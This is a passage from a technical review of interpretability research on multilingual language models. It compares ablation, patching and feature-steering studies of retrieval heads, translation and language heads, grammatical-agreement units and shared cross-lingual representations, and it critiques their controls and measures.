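| 15 retrieval | 72.0% | 62.4% | 52.4% | 48.0% | 58.7% |
| 25 random | 69.2% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 27.2% | 52.0% |
| 25 retrieval | 56.0% | 42.0% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 38.9% |
| 50 random | 67.2% | 45.2% | 41.6% | 14.0% | 42.0% |
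| 50 retrieval | 20.8% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 13.1% |

Masking the 15 heads that best fit the definition of a retrieval head did less damage on average than masking 15 random heads, although retrieval heads look essential when 50 are masked. The same happened in Qwen (21.4% with 15 retrieval heads masked, 19.2% with 15 random ones). Self-repair or redundancy could explain why the first 15 were dispensable, but a strong retrieval pattern still did not identify the heads whose removal did the most damage.

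In the one German example that Patel and colleagues describe at length, they masked the heads with the highest scores for German. If they chose heads separately for each language throughout, the results are harder to compare across languages, because they show how much each language needs its own top heads rather than whether a fixed set is necessary in all of them.

The other detail is the masking method. They set all of a head's attention scores to the same large negative number before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights summing to one. They say this brings the weights close to zero, but equal scores produce equal weights, however negative the scores are. As written, the method would make the head average over all the tokens it can see instead of silencing it, so the damage could come partly from that average.

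#### Retrieval across languages

Patel and colleagues also looked for what they call retrieval-transition heads, which attend to the matching source word when the hidden sentence and the answer are in different languages. Masking 25 of them cut Llama's average maths accuracy to 6.7%, compared with 38.9% when ordinary retrieval heads were masked. Even English accuracy fell from 73.2% to 3.6%, which suggests that these heads do more than translate.

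The two kinds of head are less distinct than Patel and colleagues claim. Depending on the language, 8 to 10 of the top 25 heads of each kind appeared on both lists, while two random lists would share fewer than one on average. Patel and colleagues call this overlap minimal.

### When random removal does most of the damage

Masking 50 random heads lowered the Swahili maths score from 48% to 14%, so 34 of the 44 points lost when retrieval heads were masked could be lost without targeting retrieval heads. If a component is necessary whenever removing it worsens performance, these random heads are necessary for Swahili maths too. A useful claim of necessity must therefore show that masking the targeted heads does more damage than masking comparable random ones in the same language. The top 15 retrieval heads fail this test in Swahili, where masking them didn't change the score and masking random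 heads lowered it by almost 20 points.

The same internal damage can reduce accuracy more in a language the model handles less well. Suppose the correct token's logit is 4.0 above the next highest in English but only 1.0 above it in Swahili. If removing random heads lowers both margins by 1.5, the model still predicts the correct token in English but not in Swahili. In a maths problem, one wrong token early on can also make the rest of the solution wrong. Accuracy would then fall much further in Swahili, even though the heads contributed equally in both languages.

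Subtracting the random result does not fully solve this. With 50 heads masked, accuracy compares with the random control as follows:

| | English | Chinese | German | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points below random masking | 46.4 | 19.6 | 39.6 | 10.0 |
| Share of the remaining accuracy lost | 69% | 43% | 95% | 71% |

The drop in score from masking retrieval heads instead of random ones is much smaller in Swahili than in English, but it is about the same as a proportion of each language's score under random masking. Neither comparison is obviously the right measure of how much a language depends on these heads, because Swahili's score could fall by only 14 more points. Measuring the drop in the right answer's logit would avoid this limit and show damage too small to change an answer.

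The random-head result is uncertain because Patel and colleagues report one result for each number of heads removed. A few heads that happen to matter a lot for Swahili could explain much of the loss. Repeating the control with many random sets would show whether Swahili performance is fragile in general or fell because of the particular heads drawn.

Swahili looked fragile on some tests, but not on multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, where masking 25 random heads lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 0.3 points from 22.6%. Llama's fell by 0.6 points, but from 13.3%, which is close to guessing on questions with up to ten options. A model that can barely do the task in a language will look robust in that language because its accuracy can't fall much further.

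Accuracy may fall in two languages for different reasons. Patel and colleagues had another language model classify Qwen's errors on questions that it normally got right but got wrong with either kind of head masked. With 25 retrieval heads masked, 84% of the Swahili errors were incoherent text, compared with 10% in English and 13% in German. Most English and German errors were fluent answers in which the model missed or incorrectly recalled information. A human annotator agreed with the classifier in 39 of 50 cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is far too large for misclassification to explain. Masking seems to have broken the model's ability to write Swahili, so a lower Swahili score is poor evidence that the model uses retrieval heads in Swahili as it does in English.

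### Units for grammatical agreement

Syntactic agreement offers a cleaner test than maths because the model only has to score one sentence of a pair above the other. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses such pairs to find relevant units in seven models. Each unit is a single coordinate of the residual stream after a given layer. Setting a unit to zero removes everything earlier layers have written to that coordinate, so this differs from removing one feed-forward neuron.

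The study covers 67 English grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each. For every unit, the researchers took the size of its activation at the last token, ignoring the sign, and computed

t = (a_g − a_u) / √(s_g²/n + s_u²/n)

where a_g and a_u are the averages over the n grammatical and n ungrammatical sentences, and s_g² and s_u² are the variances. They kept the 1% of units with the highest t. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, that is 870 units out of 87,040. The choice was fairly stable: two separate halves of the sentence pairs gave sets that overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon.

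The researchers then used half of the pairs to choose which units to remove. After removing them, they measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in each of the remaining pairs. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across all phenomena and models.

| Units removed | Chosen units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
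| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

When the researchers remove only a few units, removing the chosen ones does more harm than removing random ones. At 5%, random removal does nearly as much harm, so most of the damage is no longer evidence about grammar. The damage also varied by model. At 1%, accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek, where the chosen units are hardly necessary.

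The result for averages needs careful interpretation because the researchers replaced every removed unit with the same number, the average over all units in all layers, instead of the unit's own average. That number can be far from a unit's usual value, which may be why replacing random units with it did more harm than replacing them with zeros.

The study ran all these removals in English, and for other languages it compared only which units it found. In Gemma, the top units for agreement in English and Russian overlapped by about 10% on average, compared with 1% expected by chance. The overlap between Russian agreement and English phenomena other than agreement was about 5%. For English and Chinese, the overlap for agreement was only 2.2%. Chinese has no subject-verb agreement, so its tests covered pronouns and classifiers, the words that link a number to a noun. Units for Chinese pronouns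 overlapped no more with those for English agreement than with those for other English phenomena.

The researchers next compared units for subject-verb number agreement across 1,586 pairs drawn from 57 languages. Overlap ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. It rose with syntactic similarity, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.46, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Related languages also tend to share vocabulary and spelling, and Karne's comparison of Serbian in two scripts showed that spelling alone can change which features are active.

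Training data is another possible confound, because models usually see far more text in some languages than in others. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training small bilingual models from scratch. Each model learned one of 15 first languages and then English, with 64 million sentences available in each language. They also filtered out sentences that mixed languages. The neurons involved in English grammar still overlapped more with those for the first language when the two languages were syntactically closer. This relationship was stronger when the model had trained longer on the first language before seeing English.

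Issam and colleagues also removed neurons to find out how placing a first-language translation before an English sentence affects the model's grammatical choices. They traced the effect to attention in the late layers rather than to the feed-forward layers. This is causal evidence that one language can influence another through particular parts of the model, though only for text that contains both languages.

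No one has yet tested the overlap across 57 languages with a matching ablation. Researchers could zero the units found in Czech and measure how well the model handles agreement in Czech, Serbo-Croatian and Breton, using random units from the same layers as a control. If the overlapping units serve the same function across languages, performance should fall almost as much in Serbo-Croatian as in Czech, and no more in Breton than it does when random units are removed.

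### Comparing attention similarity with ablation head by head

No published study seems to have measured, for every head in one multilingual model, both how similarly the head attends across languages and how much damage removing it does in each language. Gidi and colleagues come closest. They gave every head a patching score, but compared attention only for heads that were among the 20 most important in both languages of a pair.

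The high similarity they found among these heads cannot show that similar attention predicts importance, because they did not measure similarity for unimportant heads. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 heads attend similarly in English and Spanish, and 20 heads are important in both languages. If 18 of those 20 (90%) attend similarly, then 882 of the other 980 (also 90%) do too, so a head's attention similarity would not help predict whether it is important.

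Patel and colleagues measured how every head attends in each language, but they masked groups of heads by rank, without separating those shared between languages from the rest. In Qwen, they could mask some of the 118 heads that retrieve in all four languages, and then an equal number that retrieve in only one. If heads are necessary in the languages where they retrieve, masking the first group should do more damage than masking random heads in every language, and masking the second should do so mainly in its own language.

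For a full comparison, researchers could run translated minimal pairs through a model and measure how similar each head's attention is across languages, using matching words and leaving out the first token. They would then ablate the heads one at a time and record how much the logit difference falls in each language. Correlating the two measures across all heads, layer by layer, would show whether attention similarity predicts necessity. Because removing one head at a time misses redundant heads, they would also need to remove equal-sized groups of similar and dissimilar heads from the same layers.

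## Translation and the choice of output language as causal tests

When an ablation lowers a model's Swahili score, the model may have lost the mechanism for the task or just the ability to write Swahili. Translation makes the two easier to separate because it changes a sentence's language while keeping its meaning. For example, a model asked to translate "The keys are on the table" into French might write "Las llaves están en la mesa", which has the right meaning but is in Spanish. It might instead write "Le chat dort" (the cat is sleeping), which is French but means something else. Removing components that handle content should therefore cause different errors from removing components that handle language.

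### Language heads and translation heads

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) searched for both kinds of component in Gemma-3-12B and several other open models. Their clean prompt has five English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a sixth English sentence. It has no instruction, so only the examples indicate the task. They corrupted this prompt in two ways. In one version, the example translations are correct but in a mix of other languages, so the prompt doesn't show which language to write in. In the other, the examples are unrelated French sentences, so the prompt doesn't show that the task is translation.

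They then ran each corrupted prompt with one head's output set to its average over clean prompts, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose. Because a translation has many tokens, they ran this test at the token where predictions differed most between the clean and corrupted prompts. Heads that raise the log-probability under the first kind of corruption are language heads, and heads that raise it under the second are translation heads.

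Lasnier and colleagues repeated the search for 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back. Fewer than 1% of heads stood out, and they were largely the same heads in every direction. The top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13, so about 23% of the heads on each list were also on the other. The two sets are mostly disjoint, as Lasnier and colleagues say, but they overlap more than two random lists of this size, which would share only about 5%.

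To test whether the heads are necessary, they set the top heads of each kind to zero and explicitly instructed the model to translate. The results depended on the direction of translation.

| Heads set to zero | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Output mixes several languages; quality collapses | Output stays in English; quality falls gradually |
| Translation heads | Model repeats the source or translates badly; quality falls gradually | Output stays in English; quality collapses |

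Removing 1% of the heads caused substantial damage, more than removing random heads did. Without the top 1% of language heads, the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating from English.

If removing one set of heads damages the choice of language more than the meaning, choosing a language might be the more fragile ability. But if removing a second set damages the meaning more, fragility cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with different brain injuries.

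The ablations come close to a double dissociation but fall short in two ways. First, BLEU compares the words of the output with those of a reference translation, so a perfect Spanish translation scores almost nothing when the reference is French. The drop in BLEU after the model loses its language heads therefore doesn't show whether it kept the meaning. Second, a model that repeats the English source after losing its translation heads has failed both to translate and to write in the target language. Translating every output into one language before scoring its meaning would solve the first problem.

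Setting the language heads to zero made translations into English worse, even though the model doesn't seem to need these heads to produce English. English seems to be its default language, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to its mostly English training data. Either the heads do more than choose a language or setting them to zero disrupts other parts of the model.

#### Adding the two signals separately

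Lasnier and colleagues also tested sufficiency. They gave the model an English sentence with no instruction or examples, and added the average outputs of the top heads to the residual stream. With 1% of each kind of head, translations from English averaged 34.9 BLEU, compared with 37.5 when the prompt included five examples. Translations were much worse when they added the outputs of only one kind.

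Five published examples show the errors that occur when the outputs of only one kind of head are added. With only the translation heads' outputs, the model translated all five sentences, but put two into Chinese and one into Spanish instead of French. With only the language heads' outputs, it wrote French every time, but answered two sentences with just "Vrai" (true). It translated the other three correctly, so steering the model towards French is sometimes enough to make it translate, though five examples are too few to show how often.

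Translation quality also stayed about the same when the translation heads' outputs were combined with language heads' outputs from a different direction, except in directions involving Wolof, which the model handles poorly. So the signal to translate seems to depend little on the language pair, although this test does not move the meaning of any particular word between languages.

### Scoring meaning and language separately

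Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, scored the meaning and the language of a model's answers separately. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. They showed it coloured shapes and asked questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. The unmodified model always named the right shape in the language of the question.

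Suppose the model answers "circle" to an English question about one image and "étoile" (star) to a French question about another. A researcher patches some heads' outputs from the French run into the English run. If the heads carry only the language, the answer becomes "cercle", a word neither original run produced. If they carry only the shape, it becomes "star". If it becomes "étoile", the patch has copied the French answer.

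Gandikota and colleagues ranked all 1,152 attention heads by how well they changed only the output language, and called the top 16 language heads. They compared these with 32 gaze heads they had found on a different task, which read from the part of the image that the question is about.

| Heads patched | Language changes, shape stays | Shape changes, language stays |
|---|---|---|
| 16 language heads | 95.3% | 0.0% |
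| 32 gaze heads | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| 32 random heads | 0.3% | 0.0% |

This double dissociation is much cleaner than the one in translation, but it shows what the heads can change rather than which heads the model needs, and it covers only answers of about one word. When the images showed 16 kinds of object instead of four shapes, patching the language heads still changed the language in 87.6% of cases, but patching the same gaze heads changed the object in only 9.8%. A new search found 32 heads that changed the object in 86.1% of cases. So which heads carry the meaning depends on what the images show, but the language of the question makes little difference.

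### Chinese answers that stay Chinese

Gandikota and colleagues then set the 16 language heads to their average outputs for English questions, instead of using values from a second run. The model answered in English every time, whether the question was in German, French or Chinese. By this test, the same heads control the language of the answer in all three cases.

Setting the heads to zero produced different results. The table shows how often the model answered in English when the question was in another language. The additional heads come from a separate search for each language.

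| Heads set to zero | German question | French question | Chinese question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 language heads | 99.6% | 88.4% | 0% |
| The 16 and 64 random heads | 92% | 85% | 0% |
| 64 additional heads alone | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| The 16 and the 64 additional heads | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Zeroing the 16 heads nearly always turned German and French answers into English but left Chinese answers in Chinese. A researcher who ran only this test might conclude that Chinese doesn't use these heads, while one who only set them to English averages might conclude that all three languages depend on them.

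The rest of the table shows that Chinese has a second route. Removing either set of heads alone left the answers in Chinese, while removing both turned 90% of them into English. Some of the information about the output language is already in the residual stream early. Setting the stream at layer 8 to its English average had no effect alone, but it turned 89% of Chinese answers into English when the 16 heads were also set to zero. French has a weaker second route, and Gandikota and colleagues found none for German.

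Language C in the earlier example had the same kind of redundancy, where a second head supplied the information that the first no longer did. The two interventions disagree because zeroing the heads only removes their support for Chinese, while replacing them with English averages also adds support for English, which outweighs the second route's support for Chinese. The 16 heads are sufficient to switch all three languages to English, but necessary only for German and, to a lesser extent, French.

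The second route may depend on the model as much as on the language. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the search in two smaller versions of the model. In the 4B version, zeroing its own language heads turned 54% of German and French answers into English but no Chinese ones. In the 2B version, the same test left only 7% of Chinese answers in Chinese. Meaning and language were also less separate in the 2B version, where patching the language heads copied the other run's whole answer in 55.7% of cases and changed only the language in 23.7%.

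### Shared heads for translating into different languages

If translation heads handle meaning, the same ones should work for every target language. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested this with function vectors. A function vector is a single vector, built from a model's own activations, that makes the model perform a task without examples or instructions. To build one for English-French translation, they:

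1. Gave the model pairs of English words and their French translations, followed by a new English word.
2. Shuffled the French words, so that the pairs no longer matched.
3. Set one head's output on the shuffled prompt to its average over the correct prompts, and measured the rise in the probability of the right translation.
4. Added up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

They also built vectors for German and Spanish, and compared the top ten heads across target languages. Eight of the ten were the same for every target in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya. These models have hundreds of heads, so even two lists of ten chosen at random would usually have none in common.

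But the method is biased towards finding shared heads. The shuffled prompt still contains French words, so a head that only signals "write French" behaves much the same on both prompts, and patching it has little effect. The search therefore finds heads that connect words with their translations, like the translation heads of Lasnier and colleagues, and largely misses language heads. The three target languages are also all European and written in the Latin alphabet.

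The vectors themselves worked for a wider range of languages. Laiyk and colleagues added each one to the residual stream as the model processed 120 new English words, and measured the rank of the correct translation in ten languages. The average rank improved in all ten, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The model couldn't necessarily translate into them, though, since a move from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement. The effect can also vary greatly between languages. In one Llama example, the probability of the Spanish word for "password" rose by 21 percentage points, while that of the Chinese word rose by only half a point.

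Laiyk and colleagues also removed the vector's direction from the residual stream, which lowered the rank of correct translations into several languages. On 11 other tests, including multiple-choice questions in German, Spanish and French, accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. The direction therefore seems to matter mainly for translation, but comparing it with a random direction would show how much of the drop in rank is specific to it.

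#### A score for 56 directions

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* compares all 56 translation directions between English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew, 42 of which don't involve English. The hypothesis is that models translate by turning the source sentence into features that are not specific to any language, then writing the target sentence from those features.

To score each head, the researchers fixed a correct translation r and gave the model either the matching source sentence (prompt p) or a different one (prompt p′). The model's preference is

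M = log P(r | p) − log P(r | p′)

A high M means that the model makes r much more likely when it has read the right source. Let z be a head's output on p and z′ its output on p′. The head's effect is the change in M when its output goes from z′ to z. Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers estimated this from a slope, here that of M, instead of testing every head separately:

effect ≈ ∇M · (z − z′)

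For example, if M rises by 0.4 for each unit of the head's output in some direction, and z is 2 units further in that direction than z′, the estimated effect is 0.8. A positive effect means the head favours the correct translation. Both prompts ask for the same target language, so this score, like the one for function vectors, finds heads that carry meaning rather than those that choose the language.

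The same attention heads scored highly in almost every translation direction. Of the ten strongest in Llama-3.1-8B, nine ranked among the top 30 in all 56 directions and the tenth in 55. The most widely shared heads also nearly always kept the same sign across directions. As a control, the researchers scored heads on a sentence that translated neither source. In Llama, the ten strongest heads had effects 5.2 times as large in real translation as in this control, and in Aya-23-8B the effects were 4.3 times as large.

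For each target language, the researchers then took the ten heads with the largest positive effects and replaced each head's output with its average. BLEU fell in all eight languages and both models, by roughly twice as much as when they removed ten random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads matter for translation into every language tested, but about half of the loss could come from removing any ten heads in those layers.

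### Do translation heads also do other work?

Under the interlingua hypothesis, models have shared heads for translation and also translate by reusing the parts they use within a single language. If so, removing the translation heads should harm other tasks.

On multiple-choice questions, removing the translation heads reduced the log-probability margin between the correct answer and a wrong one more than removing random heads from the same layers did.

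The grammar test gave a different result. Its margin is the log-probability of a grammatical sentence minus that of an ungrammatical version. The table shows the average over the eight languages.

| | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with all heads in place | 8.64 | 7.08 |
| Change without the ten heads that most favour the correct translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Change without ten random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
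| Change without the ten heads that most oppose the correct translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Change without ten random heads from those layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the translation heads lowered the margin by about 1% in Llama and less in Aya. The researchers acknowledge that removing random heads had an effect of similar size, slightly smaller in Llama and larger in Aya. They argue that the consistent direction is still evidence of reuse, because removing the translation heads lowered the margin in all eight languages in both models. But removing random heads lowered it in seven of the eight in both models, so the consistent direction is weak evidence too.

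Removing the heads that oppose the correct translation raised the grammar margin in every language, while the random control had almost no average effect in Llama and a small negative one in Aya. This suggests that some heads suppress both correct translations and grammatical sentences. The effect is small (about 2% of Llama's margin), and it doesn't show that either task needs these heads.

The ablations therefore support a narrower claim of reuse. Heads that matter for translation also contribute to answering questions, but there is no good evidence that they are needed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One possible reason is that translation and question answering both require the model to carry content from earlier text to where it writes the answer, while choosing between "are" and "is" requires much less of this.

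Even the result for multiple-choice questions seems to conflict with that of Laiyk and colleagues, who removed a translation signal with little effect on such questions. Both results could be right, because removing a head removes everything it writes, while removing a direction removes only one signal. A head could write a translation signal along one direction and something useful for other tasks along another. Laiyk and colleagues also measured accuracy, which can stay the same when a margin shrinks.

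*The Interlingua Hypothesis* makes two further arguments, about whole models rather than particular heads. First, how well a model answers questions in the source and target languages predicted much of the variation in BLEU (74% in Llama and 51% in Aya). Allowing for an interaction between the two languages improved the prediction by less than one percentage point. However, separate mechanisms for each language pair could produce the same pattern if each one's quality depended on how much text the model had seen in the two languages.

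Second, they trained Llama further on text that was mostly in Xhosa and contained no translations. Its BLEU score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8, almost the same as after training on paired Xhosa and English sentences (24.9). This is stronger evidence of reuse, since the model improved at translation without being trained on it, but it doesn't identify which parts the model reuses.

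### Heads that attend to the right place without being needed

Some translations depend on earlier sentences. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model has to know the gender of the noun "it" refers to. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. They gave models several versions of a translation that differed only in the critical word, and counted how often the models gave the correct version the highest probability.

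Maka and colleagues modified a head's attention rather than removing the head. They gave a chosen position a total weight of C and scaled the other weights to add up to 1 − C. In EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, head 9 in layer 14 attends strongly from the point where the model is about to write the translated pronoun to the point just before the English pronoun, for all four target languages. Yet when they varied C from 0.01 to 0.99, accuracy stayed within the 99% confidence interval for the unmodified model in every language.

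They found the same for head 9 in layer 24, which appears to help identify a missing verb. English speakers can answer "I did" where speakers of some other languages have to repeat the main verb, so the model must find that verb earlier in the text. The head attends to the right place, but changing how strongly it attends there had no clear effect on accuracy.

Head 9 in layer 14 would count as a shared part of pronoun translation in four languages if we judged by attention, but that attention doesn't seem necessary in any of them. Maka and colleagues suggest that other heads perform the same function, such as head 9 in layer 15, which attends to the English pronoun itself.

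Their experiment doesn't show whether the head itself is necessary. Even at a weight of 0.01, it still copies something from the other positions, and some of those may carry the same information. The confidence interval is also quite wide for this purpose. For German pronouns, it extends 0.8 points either side, or about 96 of the 12,000 examples. Because the original and modified models answered the same examples, comparing their answers example by example could reveal smaller effects.

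For German pronouns, Maka and colleagues also compared attention with effect in all 384 of the model's heads, testing ten kinds of attention link for each, such as the link from the translated pronoun to the noun it refers to. The correlation between a head's average attention and the change in accuracy when they raised C to 0.99 was only 0.05. But a head that already attends almost entirely to the right position cannot gain much from attending more, so the low correlation shows only that attention is a poor guide to which heads would help if they attended more. Attention may still indicate which heads the model needs.

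The choice of measure also changed how similar the languages looked. For pronouns, the heads with the strongest attention overlapped a lot between target languages, while the heads that most improved accuracy overlapped much less. For missing verbs, the overlap was large by both measures. The difference for pronouns may be partly because EuroLLM-1.7B had little room to improve in French and Polish. It already chose the right pronoun in about 95% of examples in those languages, compared with 85% in German, so its gains there were bound to be small and more affected by noise.

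Gandikota and colleagues avoided the problem of limited room by changing what heads read instead of how strongly they attend. The model had to read a letter from one panel of an image, and they made some heads read from a second image instead. The answer changed to the second image's letter in 93.7% of cases when they redirected the 32 gaze heads, which they had chosen by causal effect, but in only 64.8% when they redirected the 32 heads that attended most to the correct panel. Even so, the gaze heads were mostly dispensable. When the researchers stopped them from reading the image at all, the model still gave the correct letter 88.2% of the time, because it had also picked up the letter at earlier tokens.

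## Moving internal features from one language into another

A model can activate the same features in two languages and still use them differently. Patching a value from a run in one language into a run in another is therefore a stricter test than measuring overlap. If the two runs have different content, the output should change in a predictable way. If they have the same content, the output should stay the same, but it would also stay the same if the patched value had no effect.

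### Moving the meaning of a word

The translation heads that Lasnier and colleagues found carry a general signal to translate. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) moved the meaning of a single word. They gave Llama 2 7B pairs of prompts, with five example translations in each prompt. One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Across 200 pairs, the most likely output depended on the layer.

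| Layer patched | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

So from about layer 12, the last token holds the output language but not yet the word to be translated. Until it holds both, a patch can change the language without changing the meaning.

This fits two explanations. The model may represent "book" in the same way whatever the language. Or it may have a German "book", a Dutch "book" and so on, with a separate translation circuit for each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the word for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged them. They then inserted the average into the French-Chinese prompt in place of "lemon". If each vector is the sum of a concept c and a language part l_i, the average is

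c + (l_1 + … + l_5) / 5

and the concept survives intact. The model did produce the Chinese for "book", with a higher probability than when the patch came from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages brought no such gain. The result held in other models too, including Llama 2 70B and Aya-23-8B.

Dumas and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if concepts are independent of language. Their claim is slightly too strong, because five separate circuits into Chinese could produce the same result if each were roughly linear. Each would receive its own vector at a fifth of the usual strength and push a fifth as hard towards the Chinese for "book", and together they would push at full strength. A shared concept is still the simpler explanation. It also fits another of their experiments, in which the model wrote a definition about as well from an averaged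 vector as from the word itself. However, the words all stood for simple things, and the researchers did not test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods).

### Steering grammar with one feature

Dumas and colleagues moved the whole residual stream, so their experiment shows that the languages share a format but doesn't identify the features that make it up. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* reports a search for such features in 23 languages. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Aya-23-8B and of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English. For each language, they trained classifiers to detect properties such as past tense from the activations, and listed the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

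The lists for the same property overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was on the lists for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. For comparison, the shared features for two different properties, such as masculine gender and singular number, overlapped by 13.9% on average.

When the researchers removed every feature listed for at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. These scores reflect only what the classifiers depend on, and the researchers noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had much less effect on what the model wrote.

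They therefore also changed features while the model was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value often turned, for example, a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and rarely altered other grammatical properties. Sometimes it failed or produced nonsense, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each property and language. This shows that one feature can control tense in several languages. It is weaker evidence that the feature's values in ordinary French and German sentences are interchangeable, because the inserted values did not come from such sentences.

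### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer, but not how the model gets from one feature to the next. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates all of a model's feed-forward layers using sparse features. At each layer ℓ, it computes features from the vector h_ℓ that enters the feed-forward layer:

z_ℓ = ReLU(W_enc · h_ℓ + b)

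where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then approximates the output of feed-forward layer k from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

m_k ≈ Σ_{ℓ≤k} W_dec(ℓ→k) · z_ℓ + b′

A feature can write to several later layers at once, so a signal that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature instead of ten near-copies.

With these features, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. They hold the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the remaining effects between features linear. Each link then measures how much the earlier feature's output vector adds to the later feature's input. Researchers prune the graph to the features that account for most of the effect on the next token. The result is a hypothesis about which features matter, which they can test by intervening on the real model.

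Fixing the attention patterns has a cost. If a feature works by changing where a head attends, the graph does not show it.

### Swapping an operation, a word and a language in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for "small" and features for antonyms lead to features for "large", while other features represent the language and select the right word for it. The researchers then separately replaced the features for "small", antonyms and language.

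| Part replaced | Inserted instead | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym features | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Features for "small" | Features for "hot" from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Features for the prompt's language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

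These experiments exchanged features between runs with different content, and the answers changed as predicted. Features found in English changed the operation or the word in French and Chinese prompts without changing the language. However, to turn antonyms into synonyms, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the answer switched only at about four times normal in all three languages. So later parts of the model respond to the English features in the same way in each language, but normal activation would not have been enough to switch the answer. The step from "antonym" to "large" also seems to depend on where attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

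Features that were active on all three prompts were also not always influential on all three. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graph that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. Some of the missing features may have fallen just below the cutoff in one language, so 10 probably underestimates the number of features that matter in all three.

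#### Sharing and model size

Lindsey and colleagues also measured the Jaccard similarity between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation. The overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

Model size matters less in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, where Bogdanov and Huang (2026) counted how many of the 128 features active at a time were shared by two languages when a model solved the same maths problem in both. Depending on the layer, the share was 11–62% in Qwen3-1.7B and 13–51% in Qwen3-4B, a model more than twice as large. It was 4–6% in Llama-3.2-3B and 87–96% in Gemma-3-4B. Among models of this size, the model family matters far more than the number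 of parameters.

### Does the shared space lean towards English?

Even if languages share a space of concepts, that space might be closer to English than to other languages. The dispute over this began with a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues that used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. When Llama 2, whose training text was about 89% English, translated a word from French into Chinese, the English word became readable in the intermediate layers before the Chinese one did.

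The model may translate into English first. A more cautious interpretation is that it forms a concept whose vector happens to be closer to the English word than to the French or Chinese word.

Some causal evidence suggests that models favour English internally. According to *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), Schut and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 represents concepts in an English-centred space even when the prompt is in another language, and that steering vectors learned in English transfer more reliably. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work in which injecting English representations improved performance in other languages. Both results could also arise because models were trained on more English and so have cleaner English signals.

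Other evidence is more circular. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that five languages start apart in Llama-3-8B, converge in the middle layers and separate again, with some converging more than others. But the researchers assumed from earlier work that the shared space was mainly English and used English as its centre, so the convergence is not independent evidence that the space is mainly English.

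The lean toward English seems to depend on the training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) notes that a version of Llama 2 adapted to Japanese defaults to Japanese instead. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) found that English competed less strongly with the target language in Aya-23 and in Apertus, a more multilingual model, than in Llama 2.

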